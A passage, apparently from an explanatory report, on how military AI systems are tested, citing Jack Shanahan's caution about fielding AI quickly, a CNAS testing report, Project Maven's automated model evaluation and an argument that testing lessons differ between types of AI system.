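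Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, replied to this kind of argument in 2025. He said that racing China to field AI is risky because the military will discover in battle that systems do not work as intended, and "the adversary always gets a vote" (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*). A report by Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, prompted his remarks. CNAS (2025) describes the report as a case for faster, repeated testing that balances opportunity against risk.

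Some shared methods also save time. A developer that worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse imagery, told the National Academies' committee that its automated system had cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours. The system compared models on data their makers had never seen. The committee noted that such tools checked a model's accuracy in isolation, so testers would still have to test how the whole weapon behaved.

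People who disagree about which testing practices transfer often have different machines in mind. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which uses the military as its case study, argues that a criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another. Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about large general-purpose models, Richard and colleagues write about planning agents, and the National Academies' committee found that the Air Force's work had concentrated on recognising images and processing language. General benchmarks may prove little about a chatbot in a headquarters, but that is no reason to reject a car industry method for testing the brakes on an army lorry.
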